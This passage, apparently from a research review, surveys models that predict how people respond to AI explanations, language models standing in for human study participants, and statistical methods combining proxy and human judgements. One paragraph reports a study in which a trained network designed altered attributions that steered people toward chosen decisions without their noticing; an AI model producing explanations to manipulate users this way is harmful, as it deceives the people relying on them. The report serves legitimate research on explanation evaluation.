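| Variant | What changes | Increase in mean squared error (95% confidence interval) |
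|---|---|---|
| Prior only | The model ignores the map | 0.014 (0.004 to 0.024) |
| L1 distance | The model adds up pixel-by-pixel differences instead of using cosine similarity | 0.005 (0.001 to 0.010) |
| Beta distribution | The likelihood no longer rises steadily with similarity | 0.015 (0.005 to 0.025) |

All three variants did significantly worse than the full model. The maps changed the share of correct guesses by an average of 8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 17. The prior-only model predicts no change, so its mean squared error must have been about 0.08² + 0.17², or 0.035. Comparing the maps with the drawings removed about 40% of that error, with a confidence interval of 11% to 68%. The typical error fell from about 19 points to 15. Some of the remaining error is noise, since chance differences between groups this small could contribute up to 0.012.

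The L1 variant kept more than half of the improvement, so comparing the map with the drawings seems to matter more than how the model compares them.

The Beta variant is a weak alternative. Depending on its parameter, it either gives a perfect match the same likelihood as no match, or has a flat likelihood and reduces to the prior-only model. Its failure suggests that a closer match persuades people more, but many curves other than an exponential have that property, and Yang and colleagues didn't test them.

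The drawings have two weaknesses. First, participants were told to enclose the object for the true label, but the regions they believed "the robot" had attended to for the other label, so the two kinds of drawing measure different things. Second, Yang and colleagues excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew for the true labels because their outlines were too far from the average. The planned rule was stricter and would have excluded 82%, but they report that it led to the same conclusions.

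### How far the model can replace people

Yang and colleagues needed answers from 41 people and usable drawings from another 137 to predict the answers of 46 others. Because it requires so much human data, the theory is more useful for explaining human judgement than for replacing it.

It could still save work when a developer wants to compare several saliency methods on the same photographs. The priors and drawings don't depend on the method, so the developer could collect them once and predict how people would respond to each set of maps. Yang and colleagues propose using the theory this way to choose promising explanations for a human study. This assumes that λ is the same for every method, and they tested only one method. New photographs would need new drawings, unless a program could imitate the drawings as well.

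The theory also predicts a different judgement from the one a user usually has to make. Participants guessed the classifier's label without seeing it, but someone deciding whether to trust a prediction normally knows the label and doesn't need to infer it with Bayes' rule. A theory of trust would need a further step, relating how well the map fits the person's drawing for that label to how likely they are to believe the prediction. Such a step is plausible, since Müller reports that people tend to believe a model when its map highlights an informative region.

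Another limitation is that the theory predicts group averages. A rise in the average from 0.3 to 0.76 might mean that everyone revised their opinion as Bayes' rule prescribes, but it would also occur if the map completely convinced about two thirds of people and the rest ignored it.

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) shows how misleading such averages can be. It reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people learned whether an AI's answer was correct and then restated how accurate they expected it to be. On average, people's estimates moved about half as far as a Bayesian's would have. However, 67.3% of the estimates did not change at all, and the rest moved almost the full distance. Biswas and colleagues caution that an unchanged estimate could reflect rounding instead of a failure to learn. Even so, a Bayesian formula could fit the average of such data while describing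 few of the individual responses.

### Extensions to tables

No one seems to have published a direct replication of Yang and colleagues' experiment. They left text and tabular data for later work, and the closest successors deal with tabular data.

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) asked 20 students to think aloud as they guessed an AI's output from five attributes of, for example, a wine. Some saw signed attributions, drawn as bars pointing towards one label or the other. These students all settled on roughly adding up the bars, although they often looked only at the longest ones unless the total was close. This is better evidence that people add up attributions than the earlier studies of text provide, but five bars are much easier to add than the scores of every word in a passage. When the bars showed importance without direction, the students' strategies varied more. Some looked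 for earlier wines with similar values on the important attributes.

CoAX turns each strategy into a small program. Those that rely on remembered examples give each one a weight of

exp(−αd) / √t

where d is its distance from the new case, t is the time since the person saw it, and α is fitted to the person. This is Shepard's exponential again, with forgetting added. An example from four minutes ago counts half as much as an equally similar one from one minute ago. The program also drops examples that have become too faint to recall.

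Bin Rawshan and colleagues then fitted CoAX to the guesses of 335 online participants, choosing a strategy and parameters for each set of 18 guesses. The accuracy of simulated participants correlated at 0.988 with that of the real ones, but the simulations used parameters fitted to those same people's guesses.

The results for individual answers were less clear. When people saw signed attributions, CoAX gave their actual answers a typical probability of 73%, compared with 65% for a small neural network. But CoAX has more adjustable parameters, and the network did better on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters (21.3 against 25.7 for CoAX, where lower is better). CoAX did better on both measures when people saw importance only or no explanation.

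*Rules or Weights?* (2026), by the same researchers, models how people choose between strategies. Its program, CoXAM, scores each strategy by its expected accuracy minus a penalty for the time it takes, so it sometimes picks a slightly less accurate strategy that takes nine seconds over one that takes eleven. The researchers tested it on 340 people who predicted an AI's outputs with the help of either a list of weights or a decision tree. Across 12 conditions, its accuracy correlated at 0.91 with people's. One pattern it had to reproduce was that people classified mushrooms correctly 78.7% of the time with the decision tree on screen and 63.9% of the time without it.

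Both studies admitted only people who passed a comprehension test, which excluded 165 of 500 people in the first study and 300 of 640 in the second. The programs may therefore be poor models of users who misunderstand the display.

### Predicting whether people take advice

Other researchers have fitted models to the decisions people make with an AI's help. In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Li, Lu and Yin (2024) first had 53 people judge without help whether patients had diabetes. They used these answers to estimate how much weight people give to each of six facts, such as age and blood glucose. They then modelled three kinds of help as changes to this unaided judgement.

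Advice shifts the weights towards or away from the AI's answer, depending on how much the person trusts it. If the AI gives no advice and only highlights the two facts that most influenced it, the model's probability of a diabetes verdict is

δ · H(highlighted facts) + (1 − δ) · H(other facts)

where H is the unaided judgement applied to those facts alone. The parameter δ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the highlights redirect the person's attention.

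Li and colleagues fitted the model to half of each person's 30 decisions and tested it on the other half. The table shows the percentage of decisions it predicted correctly, alongside the percentage for the best of several standard methods, such as logistic regression.

| Help shown | People | Nudge model | Best standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and confidence from the start | 50 | 80.0 | 76.8 |
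| Advice after a first decision | 53 | 82.5 | 81.2 |
| Highlighted facts only | 46 | 71.5 | 72.8 |

The model gained most when people saw advice from the start. When people saw only highlights, and the model had to predict how they use attributions, it was no more accurate than logistic regression. It had an advantage when there were few decisions to learn from, because it already contained an estimate of how people judge unaided. The comparison leaves out the simplest rule, that people always follow the advice, which might have done well because the AI was right 87% of the time.

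The model also treats each decision separately. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, instead models trust as a state that changes from one decision to the next. Its model predicted people's reliance better than several alternatives, and the results suggested that reliance depends on the stakes and on people's experience with the AI.

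*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) makes fewer psychological assumptions. It trains a small neural network to predict people's final decisions from the case, the AI's advice and the attributions from LIME, SHAP or altered versions of them. With data from 272 people, the network correctly predicted 74% of decisions about income, 79% about reoffending, 65% about biased text and 76% about toxic text. These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, such as one that assumes people always follow the advice.

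A further experiment provides stronger evidence that the network had learned how attributions affect people. Li and Yin used the network to design attributions that would push people towards chosen decisions, then showed these attributions to new participants. Their decisions shifted as intended, and they generally noticed nothing odd about the explanations. The same method could improve decisions or make them more biased, depending on which decisions it targeted.

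## Language models as stand-ins for human judges

Li and Yin's network learned from people's decisions, and the agents in SimEvals learned from labelled cases. A language model can take a participant's place without such training, because a researcher can describe the study to it. Researchers have tested how well this works by repeating published human studies with language models as participants.

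### Turning a study into a prompt

The researcher gives a language model a prompt containing the study's instructions, any practice examples, a case, the AI's prediction and its explanation, followed by the question that participants answered. The language model responds to many such prompts under each condition, such as LIME, similar past cases or no help. The researcher then compares the average answer in each condition with the average from people.

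The attributions have to be in a form the model can read. Kenny and colleagues wrote LIME explanations as text, listing each feature with its positive or negative contribution. In another task, they supplied charts of the data as an image. A list of numbers differs slightly from what participants see, since a person may glance at only the longest bar in a chart while a model receives every value.

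Researchers usually leave some randomness in the model's answers, so that it can respond differently to the same prompt. This does not turn one model into a crowd. The variation in people's answers has two parts:

Var(y) = E[Var(y | person)] + Var(E[y | person])

Human judgements vary in two ways: one person's answers vary, and people differ from one another. Kenny and colleagues point out that sampling a model repeatedly captures the variability of its output but does not show that it reproduces the differences between people. With 400 answers from the model, a researcher can know its average precisely and still not know how a new group of people would respond.

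*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) distinguishes between two uses of simulated answers. Researchers can use them to decide which designs to test on people, or combine them statistically with a human sample. For the first use, the model mainly needs to put the conditions in the right order.

### A first replication

In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues tried to reproduce a study by Celar and Byrne. People in that study saw an app's decisions about whether drivers were over the alcohol limit or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. Some received causal explanations, which state what led to the decision, and others received counterfactual ones. Participants rated the explanations in 16 cases, predicted the app's output in 16 new cases, and rated their confidence in those predictions.

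For each of the three tasks, the original analysis tested whether familiarity mattered, whether the kind of explanation did, and whether the two interacted, giving nine results. The best two of seven language models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o Mini, reproduced six of them. The models did best at predicting the app's output and worst at reproducing people's confidence.

The score of six out of nine is hard to interpret, because a model whose answers didn't depend on the explanations or the setting would still reproduce every result where people showed no effect. It is also the best score from several models and set-ups. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues ran each model with and without its earlier answers in the prompt, and either averaged repeated runs or treated each run as a separate participant. Averaging improved the match in 11 of 14 comparisons and made no difference in the other three. Keeping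 the earlier answers generally helped too, perhaps because participants also learn from case to case.

Larger models were not consistently better. Qwen 2 72B did much better than the 7B version, but Llama 3 8B did better than the 70B version. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues acknowledge that one study of two similar kinds of explanation is a narrow test, and that the original study may have been in the models' training data.

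### Five studies and 14 models

Kenny and colleagues ran a much broader test, with nine commercial and five open models. For each model, they ranked the conditions by average score and calculated Spearman's ρ between that ranking and the human one.

| Task in the human study | Conditions | Average ρ | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a rule about blood alcohol | counterfactual explanations, causal explanations, none | 0.71 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
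| Predicting income with an AI's advice | advice with similar cases, advice with LIME, no advice | 0.67 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Deciding whether to see a recommended film | six displays, one without an explanation | 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.90 |
| Improving a classifier by editing its training data | data statistics, feature importance with rules, both | 0.57 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Deciding whether to follow a plan for getting a loan | 200 plans of different cost | 0.51 | 0.15 to 0.76 |

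The overall average was 0.65, with model averages ranging from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. Only the income and training-data tasks involved attributions or other measures of feature importance. The income task comes from the 2023 study of intuition and reliance, in which people did best with similar cases.

The models did not see exactly what people had seen. Some of the original materials no longer existed or were unavailable, so Kenny and colleagues rebuilt the cases for the income and loan tasks and used only six of the film study's 21 displays. In the training-data task, 70 healthcare professionals had used an interactive dashboard, while each model got five attempts with written feedback. These differences in materials could therefore explain either a match or a mismatch between the models' results and people's.

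The loan result measures something different from the other four. In the original study, people were moderately less willing to follow plans that required larger changes. Kenny and colleagues had no human ratings of their own 200 plans, so they measured how strongly each model's willingness ratings fell as the required changes grew. A model that ranked the plans only by the size of the changes would get the maximum score of 1, but people's willingness also depends on other things. A positive score therefore shows that a model's ratings follow the general human tendency, but a higher score does not mean that they are more like people's.

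### When the model preserves the human order

Like the two badly calibrated thermometers, a language model can misjudge every condition and still rank them as people do, provided its errors differ by less than the human gap. Kenny and colleagues write this requirement as

|ε(A) − ε(B)| < μ(A) − μ(B)

Here μ is people's average score, which is higher under A than under B, and ε is the amount by which the model's average exceeds it. In the blood alcohol study, people were right 63.6% of the time after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0% after none. If a model scored 78.0%, 75.5% and 74.0% in the same conditions, ε would be 14.4, 14.1 and 15.0 points. These errors differ by less than a point, while the gaps between the human scores are 2.2 and 2.4 points, so the model's scores would rank the three conditions in the same order as the human scores.

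The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because errors can also widen a gap without reversing it. A model that scored 85.0% with counterfactual explanations and 75.5% with causal ones would fail the condition but still rank the two types of explanation correctly.

Human gaps this small are hard to reproduce reliably. Each model answered 300 questions per condition, so an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Asking the same questions in every condition makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but chance could still reverse a real difference of two points.

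Across 26 pairs of conditions from four of the studies, Kenny and colleagues found that more of the models ordered the pair correctly when the human gap was larger (ρ = 0.54). The pairs overlap, so this is only a rough guide, but it is what one would expect from the condition. It also limits how much work the models can save. A human study needs about four times as many participants to detect a gap half as large, so language models are most reliable on the comparisons that need the fewest human participants.

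### How much the correlations show

Three of the five studies compared only three conditions. The six possible orders of three conditions have a ρ of 1, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1 with the human order, so a random order without ties scores 0.5 or more half the time. Of the models' 42 scores on these three studies, 39 were at least 0.5, compared with about 21 expected by chance.

This is weaker evidence than 42 independent scores would be, because the models were trained on much of the same text and saw the same materials. Something in the materials could push all the models towards the same order. In the blood alcohol task, for instance, the counterfactual condition paired each of the five practice examples with an altered version that had the opposite label, so models saw ten labelled examples instead of five. The extra examples would help almost any learner, whether or not it learned as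 people do.

A ρ of 0.5 alone also does not show whether a model identified the most helpful condition, which is the result a developer most wants. With three conditions, it means that either the best two or the worst two have swapped places. Nine of the 14 models scored exactly 0.5 on the income task.

Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet matched the human order perfectly on the blood alcohol and income tasks but scored −0.5 on the training-data task. This lowered their overall averages to 0.61 and 0.60, in the lower half of the table. Without the training-data task, both would have averaged about 0.88 and ranked above every other model. Kenny and colleagues recommend starting with GPT or Qwen models based on the overall results, so their advice depends heavily on a single three-way ranking. That ranking is also uncertain, because the confidence intervals for the two scores of −0.5 run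 from −1 to about 0.5.

In an audit of 420 attempts at this task, only 40 achieved a new best accuracy, and 19 of those did so by classifying one more case correctly out of 116. Understanding the information did not guarantee a human-like ranking. Another language model checked the responses and found misread numbers or rules in 43% of those from Qwen3-VL 32B and none of those from GPT-5.5. Yet Qwen3-VL's ranking agreed more closely with the human one, with a ρ of 1 compared with 0.5 for GPT-5.5.

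Kenny and colleagues also examined how many answers a researcher needs to collect. With samples of 100, the models recovered an average of 93.4% of the pairwise orders in their own full-data rankings. This figure doesn't measure agreement with people, so a model that consistently ranked the conditions the wrong way round would also score very highly. Gemma 4 31B needed the fewest answers to produce a stable ranking, but its agreement with people was below average at 0.60. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was among the models that needed the most answers, but its agreement with people was higher, at 0.76.

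A high rank correlation can also come from one obvious effect. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) repeated a study without attributions in which 50 people saw the start of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The answers covered five subjects, from law to college mathematics, and their wording was confident, moderate or doubtful. People relied on 83% to 90% of the confident answers and 6% to 15% of the doubtful ones.

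Across the 15 combinations of subject and wording, Qwen2.5 72B's answers had a rank correlation of 0.87 with people's. But a rule that ignored the subject and gave each wording its average human rate would have had a correlation of 0.94. The model's estimates of how often people relied on an answer were off by an average of 30.9 percentage points.

Differences between subjects were smaller and harder to predict. The best model in this comparison, Mistral Small, misjudged them by an average of 8.3 points, while assuming no differences gave an error of 4.6. A very small model that chose to look up every answer, and so predicted no differences, therefore beat it. Wang and Hu tested only open models of up to 72 billion parameters, so newer ones may do better. Their comparison with a rule that assumes no effect would be useful in any such study.

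### When the model does not need the explanation

The most important way a language model can fail as a stand-in for a human judge is that it can already produce the answer without the explanation. It will then score about the same with a good explanation, a poor one or none, even when a person who doesn't know the answer may need the explanation.

Kenny and colleagues ran into this problem with a second task from the study of intuition and reliance, in which participants identified people's professions from short biographies. The language models were so accurate without explanations that explanations could improve their accuracy very little. The researchers moved the task to an appendix, so the average of 0.67 for reliance comes from the income task alone. This was sensible, but it makes 0.67 an estimate for tasks where explanations can help the models, which may exclude many text tasks.

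Suppose an explanation lets its reader correct a third of the answers they would otherwise get wrong. A person who is right 60% of the time without it would improve to 73%. A model that is right 95% of the time would improve to less than 97%, so a researcher using the model as the judge would need many more answers to distinguish this explanation from a useless one.

A language model that knows more than the people it stands in for can also rank conditions in the opposite order. In the income task, Kenny and colleagues compared explained advice with no advice, and they chose cases on which the AI was right about 62.5% of the time. If a person is right 60% of the time alone, a model is right 80% of the time alone, and both follow the advice on a random fifth of the cases, the advice slightly raises the person's accuracy and lowers the model's.

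- The person's accuracy becomes 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 62.5 = 60.5%, a gain of 0.5 points.
- The model's accuracy becomes 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 62.5 = 76.5%, a loss of 3.5 points.

The model's accuracy exceeds the person's by 20 points without advice and by 16 with it. This four-point drop is far larger than the 0.5 points the person gains from advice, so the model does worse with advice and the order of the two conditions is reversed. Kenny and colleagues argue that memorised answers should raise a model's accuracy equally in every condition and preserve the order, as long as the model has room to improve. The model in this example has 20 points of room, but advice still lowers its accuracy.

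One way to keep a language model from relying on prior knowledge is to use material it cannot know. Kenny and colleagues replaced the widely published formula for blood alcohol with an invented rule about five features named x1 to x5. This removes the language model's advantage but changes the task, because people in the original study could use what they knew about drinking. A simpler precaution is to run the condition without explanations first and drop any task on which the language model is already nearly perfect.

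### Self-explanations and 28 people

A weaker model might seem to be another remedy, since it would know less. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared a weaker and a stronger model with people on the same kind of task. GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions and explained its answers in writing, and the judge then had to predict its answer to a related question. For example, GPT-4 said no when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The judge had to predict its answer if the Oscars had the same size, shape and weight as the pins.

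The 28 student participants first made these predictions from GPT-4's original answer alone and later with its explanation as well. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 acted as automatic judges. The table gives accuracy in percent. The automatic judges' figures are averages over seven kinds of follow-up question, for explanations in which GPT-4 reasoned step by step.

| Judge | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain | Gain if the judge had always guessed |
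|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 people | 61.4 | 63.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.9 | 73.9 | 30.0 | about 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.0 | 69.9 | 15.9 | about 7 |

The last column is needed because the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose. Explanations made the models decline less often. If GPT-4.1 had tossed a coin whenever it declined, explanations would have raised its accuracy from about 72% to 79%. That gain is less than half the reported one but still more than three times the human one. The human gain is small enough to be due to chance, so a researcher who relied on either model would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped.

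The stronger model gained less partly because it already predicted well without explanations. In one kind of follow-up question, Hong and Roth added relevant facts to the original question. GPT-4.1 predicted 82% of GPT-4's answers to these without an explanation, and the step-by-step reasoning raised that by only one point, its smallest gain on any kind of question. People gained six points, their largest gain. This difference may be noise, since there were only 100 human predictions per condition for each kind of question, but one would expect it if the stand-in already had information that people had to get from the explanation.

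GPT-3.5, the weaker model, was only slightly better than GPT-4.1 as a substitute for people on single questions. It made the same prediction as people 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them, while the breakdown by question type implies 56.6% for GPT-4.1 in both conditions. Two judges answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. On questions that changed an assumption, like the one about modified Oscars, GPT-3.5 agreed with people only 30% of the time when both had the explanation. GPT-3.5 may have known less than GPT-4.1, but the gaps in its knowledge were evidently different from the participants'.

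The explanations had a much larger effect on people's confidence, which rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth use one participant's comment to illustrate how people sometimes abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail. The explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and the participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous. An automatic judge scored only on accuracy would not capture the rise in confidence. In the replication by Bombassei De Bona and colleagues, language models resembled people least in their confidence.

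### Simulated users who make fewer mistakes

A language model standing in for a person can also make different mistakes than people do. The clearest evidence comes from tests of AI agents, which complete tasks by talking to a user and operating software. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark in which an agent handles online shopping requests, such as returning an order, while a language model plays the customer. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and replaced the simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The study tested the same assumption, that a language model will behave as a person would in its place, though it involved no explanations.

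When only the model playing the customer changed, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. For the comparison with people, Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had completed in all five. The average simulated success rate on these tasks was therefore 50%, close to the 45.2% the agent achieved with Americans.

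The averages hid large errors in both directions. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0%. The typical error across the six levels was 15.1 points. Some of this error probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks, since an agent that fails a task five times in a row through bad luck will tend to do better on later attempts, even with the same simulated customer.

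That cannot explain why the errors differed between groups, because every group worked from the same 18 tasks. The error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent also succeeded less often. A simulated user that works well for one population may therefore be a poor substitute for another. Adding personal details to the prompt may not help, since *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer personas fail to make language models faithful to individuals.

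Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who was at fault. With simulated customers, the agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures and the customer 40.0%. With people, the agent caused 24.5% and the customer 62.2%. Real customers misunderstood their instructions or followed only some of them, and simulated ones probably did so less often. Many participants in explanation studies make similar mistakes, like the workers in the furniture task who misread what a positive importance score meant. Testing with a language model that reads the instructions correctly would not reveal that the display confuses people.

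## Combining a few human judgements with many automatic ones

A proxy that only roughly matches human judgement can still save work if people judge some of the cases. A developer comparing explanation methods can use the proxy to narrow the field and then test the remaining methods on people. If every prediction must be judged individually, the developer can use the proxy for the clear cases and have people judge the doubtful ones. If only an average matters, such as the share of predictions that people would accept, the developer can correct the proxy's figure with a small sample of human judgements.

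### Screening before a human study

Suppose a developer has eight explanation methods but can test only three on people. SimEvals or a language model could pick the three. This works even if the automatic scores are all far from people's, as long as the three include the method that helps people most.

An automatic proxy is less likely to rank two methods in the wrong order when the true gap between them is larger. Suppose the difference between the proxy's errors on two methods follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The proxy will then rank them in the wrong order 2% of the time if the true gap is 10 points, 16% if it is 5 points, and 34% if it is 2 points. The developer should therefore drop the methods that score far below the best and keep any that are nearly tied with it.

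Language models tend to exaggerate effects, so a large gap in the proxy's scores does not guarantee a large gap among people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reports repeating 156 psychology and management experiments with language models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If ten out of 100 designs really worked, a screen with those rates, the highest for any model, would keep eight of the ten and 75 of the 90 that did not work. A significant result from a language model is therefore a poor reason to expect one from people, though ranking designs by the size of the effect may work better than keeping every significant one.

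Kenny and colleagues recommend estimating in advance how large the human differences are likely to be, and always including a condition without explanations. They also suggest trying models from different families and averaging over several wordings of the prompt. About 100 answers per condition is a reasonable start, but the researcher should keep collecting answers until the confidence intervals are narrow enough to compare the conditions.

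If a screen discards the best method, the researcher may never find out, because the human study covers only the methods that remain. One safeguard is to add a randomly chosen rejected method to each human study. A single rejected method that does well proves little, but if this happens repeatedly, the screen is not working.

### Letting the proxy decide the clear cases

*This human study* and Kenny and colleagues deal with averages, but a company that checks a model's answers needs a verdict on each one. *CoAnnotating* (2023) divides such work between a language model and people. It measures how much the model's responses to each item vary, gives the model the items with the least variation and sends the rest to people.

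Sending a proxy's least confident verdicts to people works well only if those are the verdicts people are most likely to disagree with. A proxy that agrees with people 70% of the time is useful if nearly all the disagreements are among its least confident verdicts. Even at 90% agreement, routing by confidence cannot target the disagreements if they are spread evenly over all confidence levels.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, studied language models that chose the better of two summaries or chatbot answers. The models were overconfident. On one test, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of people 72% of the time, but its confidence differed from its rate of agreement by an average of 22 points. Jung and colleagues reduced this gap to about 10 points by simulating five annotators. For each annotator, they showed the model five examples of a real person's choices before asking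 it to choose. They then averaged the model's probabilities across the five annotators.

They also needed a rule for how confident a model must be before anyone relies on it. Using about 500 pairs that people had judged, they started with a very high threshold and lowered it step by step. At each step they calculated an upper bound on the rate of disagreement with people, and stopped before the bound passed their chosen limit. For example, if people disagree with 20 of 200 confident verdicts, the observed rate is 10%, but a 90% upper bound is about 13%.

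The table shows why the bound matters. The goal was at least 85% agreement with people's judgements of chatbot answers, and each rule was tested 1,000 times, each time on a different random split of the data.

| Rule for accepting a verdict | Pairs judged | Runs that met the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every GPT-4 verdict | 100% | 0% |
| Accept GPT-4 when its confidence is at least 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
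| Use the lowest GPT-4 threshold with 85% observed agreement | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Use the upper bound, trying two cheaper models before GPT-4 | 63.2% | 91.0% |

A threshold that only just meets the goal on the calibration data will miss it on new data about half the time. The upper bound leaves a margin, and thresholds set with it met the goal in slightly more than the intended 90% of runs.

Jung and colleagues left the remaining pairs without a verdict. Giving these to people would mean human judgement of about 3,700 of every 10,000 pairs, plus the 500 for calibration. These pairs would also be harder than average. In a related test, an average of 82% of people sided with the majority on pairs the models had declined to judge, compared with 90% on the others. One person's verdict is therefore less reliable on the pairs routed to people, and each pair may need verdicts from several people.

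*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds on an uncertainty score to send each item to a fast model, a slower reasoning model or a person. It looks for the pair of thresholds with the lowest cost that keeps the error rate below a limit with high probability. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it cut costs by 78.51% compared with sending everything to people, while keeping errors below 5%. However, the "human" answers came from the benchmark's answer key, whereas real people would make mistakes and disagree, especially about whether to trust a prediction.

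Routing fails when the proxy is confident and wrong, because no person reviews those cases. People should therefore judge a random sample of the verdicts that were accepted without human review. If they agree with all of 100 such verdicts, the true rate of disagreement is probably below 3%. The sample needs to record whether people agree with the proxy. A threshold set with labels of whether answers were correct, like those that Ye and Durrett used for their calibrator, limits wrong answers rather than disagreement with people.

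### Correcting the proxy's average

Suppose a proxy accepts 80% of 10,000 predictions, and a researcher wants to know what share people would accept. If the researcher treated the proxy's verdicts as human ones, the 95% confidence interval would be 79.2% to 80.8%. That interval is narrow because the sample is large, but it doesn't account for the proxy's errors.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small human sample to estimate those errors and remove them. For an average, their method is closely related to an older one from survey sampling. With N automatic judgements and n cases that both people and the proxy have judged, the corrected average is

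θ = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) − (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ) − yᵢ]

Here f is the proxy's verdict and y is the human one, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The first sum covers the N cases without human judgements, and the second covers the n cases with them.

Suppose people judge 200 further predictions, chosen at random from the same source. They accept 70% and the proxy accepts 78%, so the proxy is 8 points too lenient. Subtracting 8 points from the proxy's 80% acceptance rate on the large set gives a corrected estimate of 72%. This is higher than the 70% in the human sample because the proxy accepted only 78% there, which suggests that those 200 predictions were a little less acceptable than usual.

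Whether 72% is a better estimate than 70% depends on how often the proxy and people disagree on individual predictions. The same acceptance rates can occur with very different amounts of disagreement, as these two possible sets of 200 judgements show.

| Verdicts | 15% disagreement | 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 133 | 118 |
| Only the proxy accepts | 23 | 38 |
| Only people accept | 7 | 22 |
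| Both reject | 37 | 22 |

The standard error of the corrected estimate is

√[ Var(f − y)/n + Var(f)/N ]

The difference f − y is 1, −1 or 0, and its average is 0.08. Its variance is therefore the disagreement rate minus 0.08². With 15% disagreement, this is 0.1436, and the standard error is

√(0.1436/200 + 0.16/10,000) = 0.027

or 2.7 points. The 200 human judgements alone have a standard error of √(0.21/200), or 3.2 points. It would take about 286 human judgements without a proxy to reach 2.7 points, so the proxy has added the equivalent of 86 people's verdicts.

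With 30% disagreement, the variance of f − y is 0.2936 and the standard error rises to 3.9 points, so the researcher would do better to ignore the proxy. In this example, the correction stops helping when disagreement exceeds about 21%.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this problem by adjusting how much weight the proxy gets. Their estimate starts from the human average and adds part of the difference between the proxy's two averages:

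θ(λ) = (average of y) + λ · [(proxy's average on the N) − (proxy's average on the n)]

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the proxy. The best value is

λ = Cov(y, f) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(f)]

where Cov(y, f) is the covariance, which is positive when people tend to accept the predictions that the proxy accepts. In the example, it is the share that both accept minus the product of the two acceptance rates. With 15% disagreement, that is 0.665 − 0.70 × 0.78 = 0.119, and λ is 0.73. With 30% disagreement, the covariance is only 0.044 and λ is 0.27. The estimates become 71.5% and 70.5%.

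The table gives each method's standard error, in points, and the number of human judgements that would be equally precise on their own.

| Method | 15% disagreement | 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements alone | 3.2 (200) | 3.2 (200) |
| Full correction | 2.7 (286) | 3.9 (142) |
| Tuned correction | 2.5 (325) | 3.2 (211) |

In large samples, the tuned version is at least as precise as human judgements alone. It can also use a proxy that tends to accept what people reject, because λ can be negative.

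The proxy's verdicts must correlate with people's, but they need not be accurate, since the correction removes any constant leniency or strictness. If r is the correlation between the two on single predictions, and automatic judgements are unlimited, combining them with n human judgements gives an estimate as precise as n/(1 − r²) human judgements alone would. With 200 human judgements, a correlation of 0.5 gives the precision of 267, and a correlation of 0.9 gives that of 1,053. The best of the seven scores for counterfactual explanations had a correlation of 0.31 with people's ratings, which would give 200 judgements the precision of only 221.

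The gains in real studies have also been small. *This human study* describes a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. Together they were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Another project used 100 human responses to correct simulated answers to two large surveys and gained up to 14%. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) applied an earlier version of the idea, combining human ratings of machine-written text with automatic scores, and reported gains of 3% to 16%.

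The method also works for comparing two explanation methods. If a researcher collects 200 human judgements for each, the difference between their acceptance rates has to be about 9 points to be statistically significant. With the tuned correction and 15% disagreement, about 7 points would be enough. This helps, but many real differences between explanation methods are smaller than that.

A weak proxy is easy to detect because λ will be near zero and the interval will be no narrower than the one from human judgements alone. A biased human sample is harder to notice. If people judge only easy predictions, on which the proxy rarely errs, the correction will be too small and the interval will not reflect the bias.

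Training or adjusting the proxy on the same 200 judgements causes a similar problem, because the proxy will seem to make fewer errors than it does on new cases. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) presents a version of the method for researchers who have to train the proxy on their human sample. It gave more precise results than setting part of the sample aside for training.

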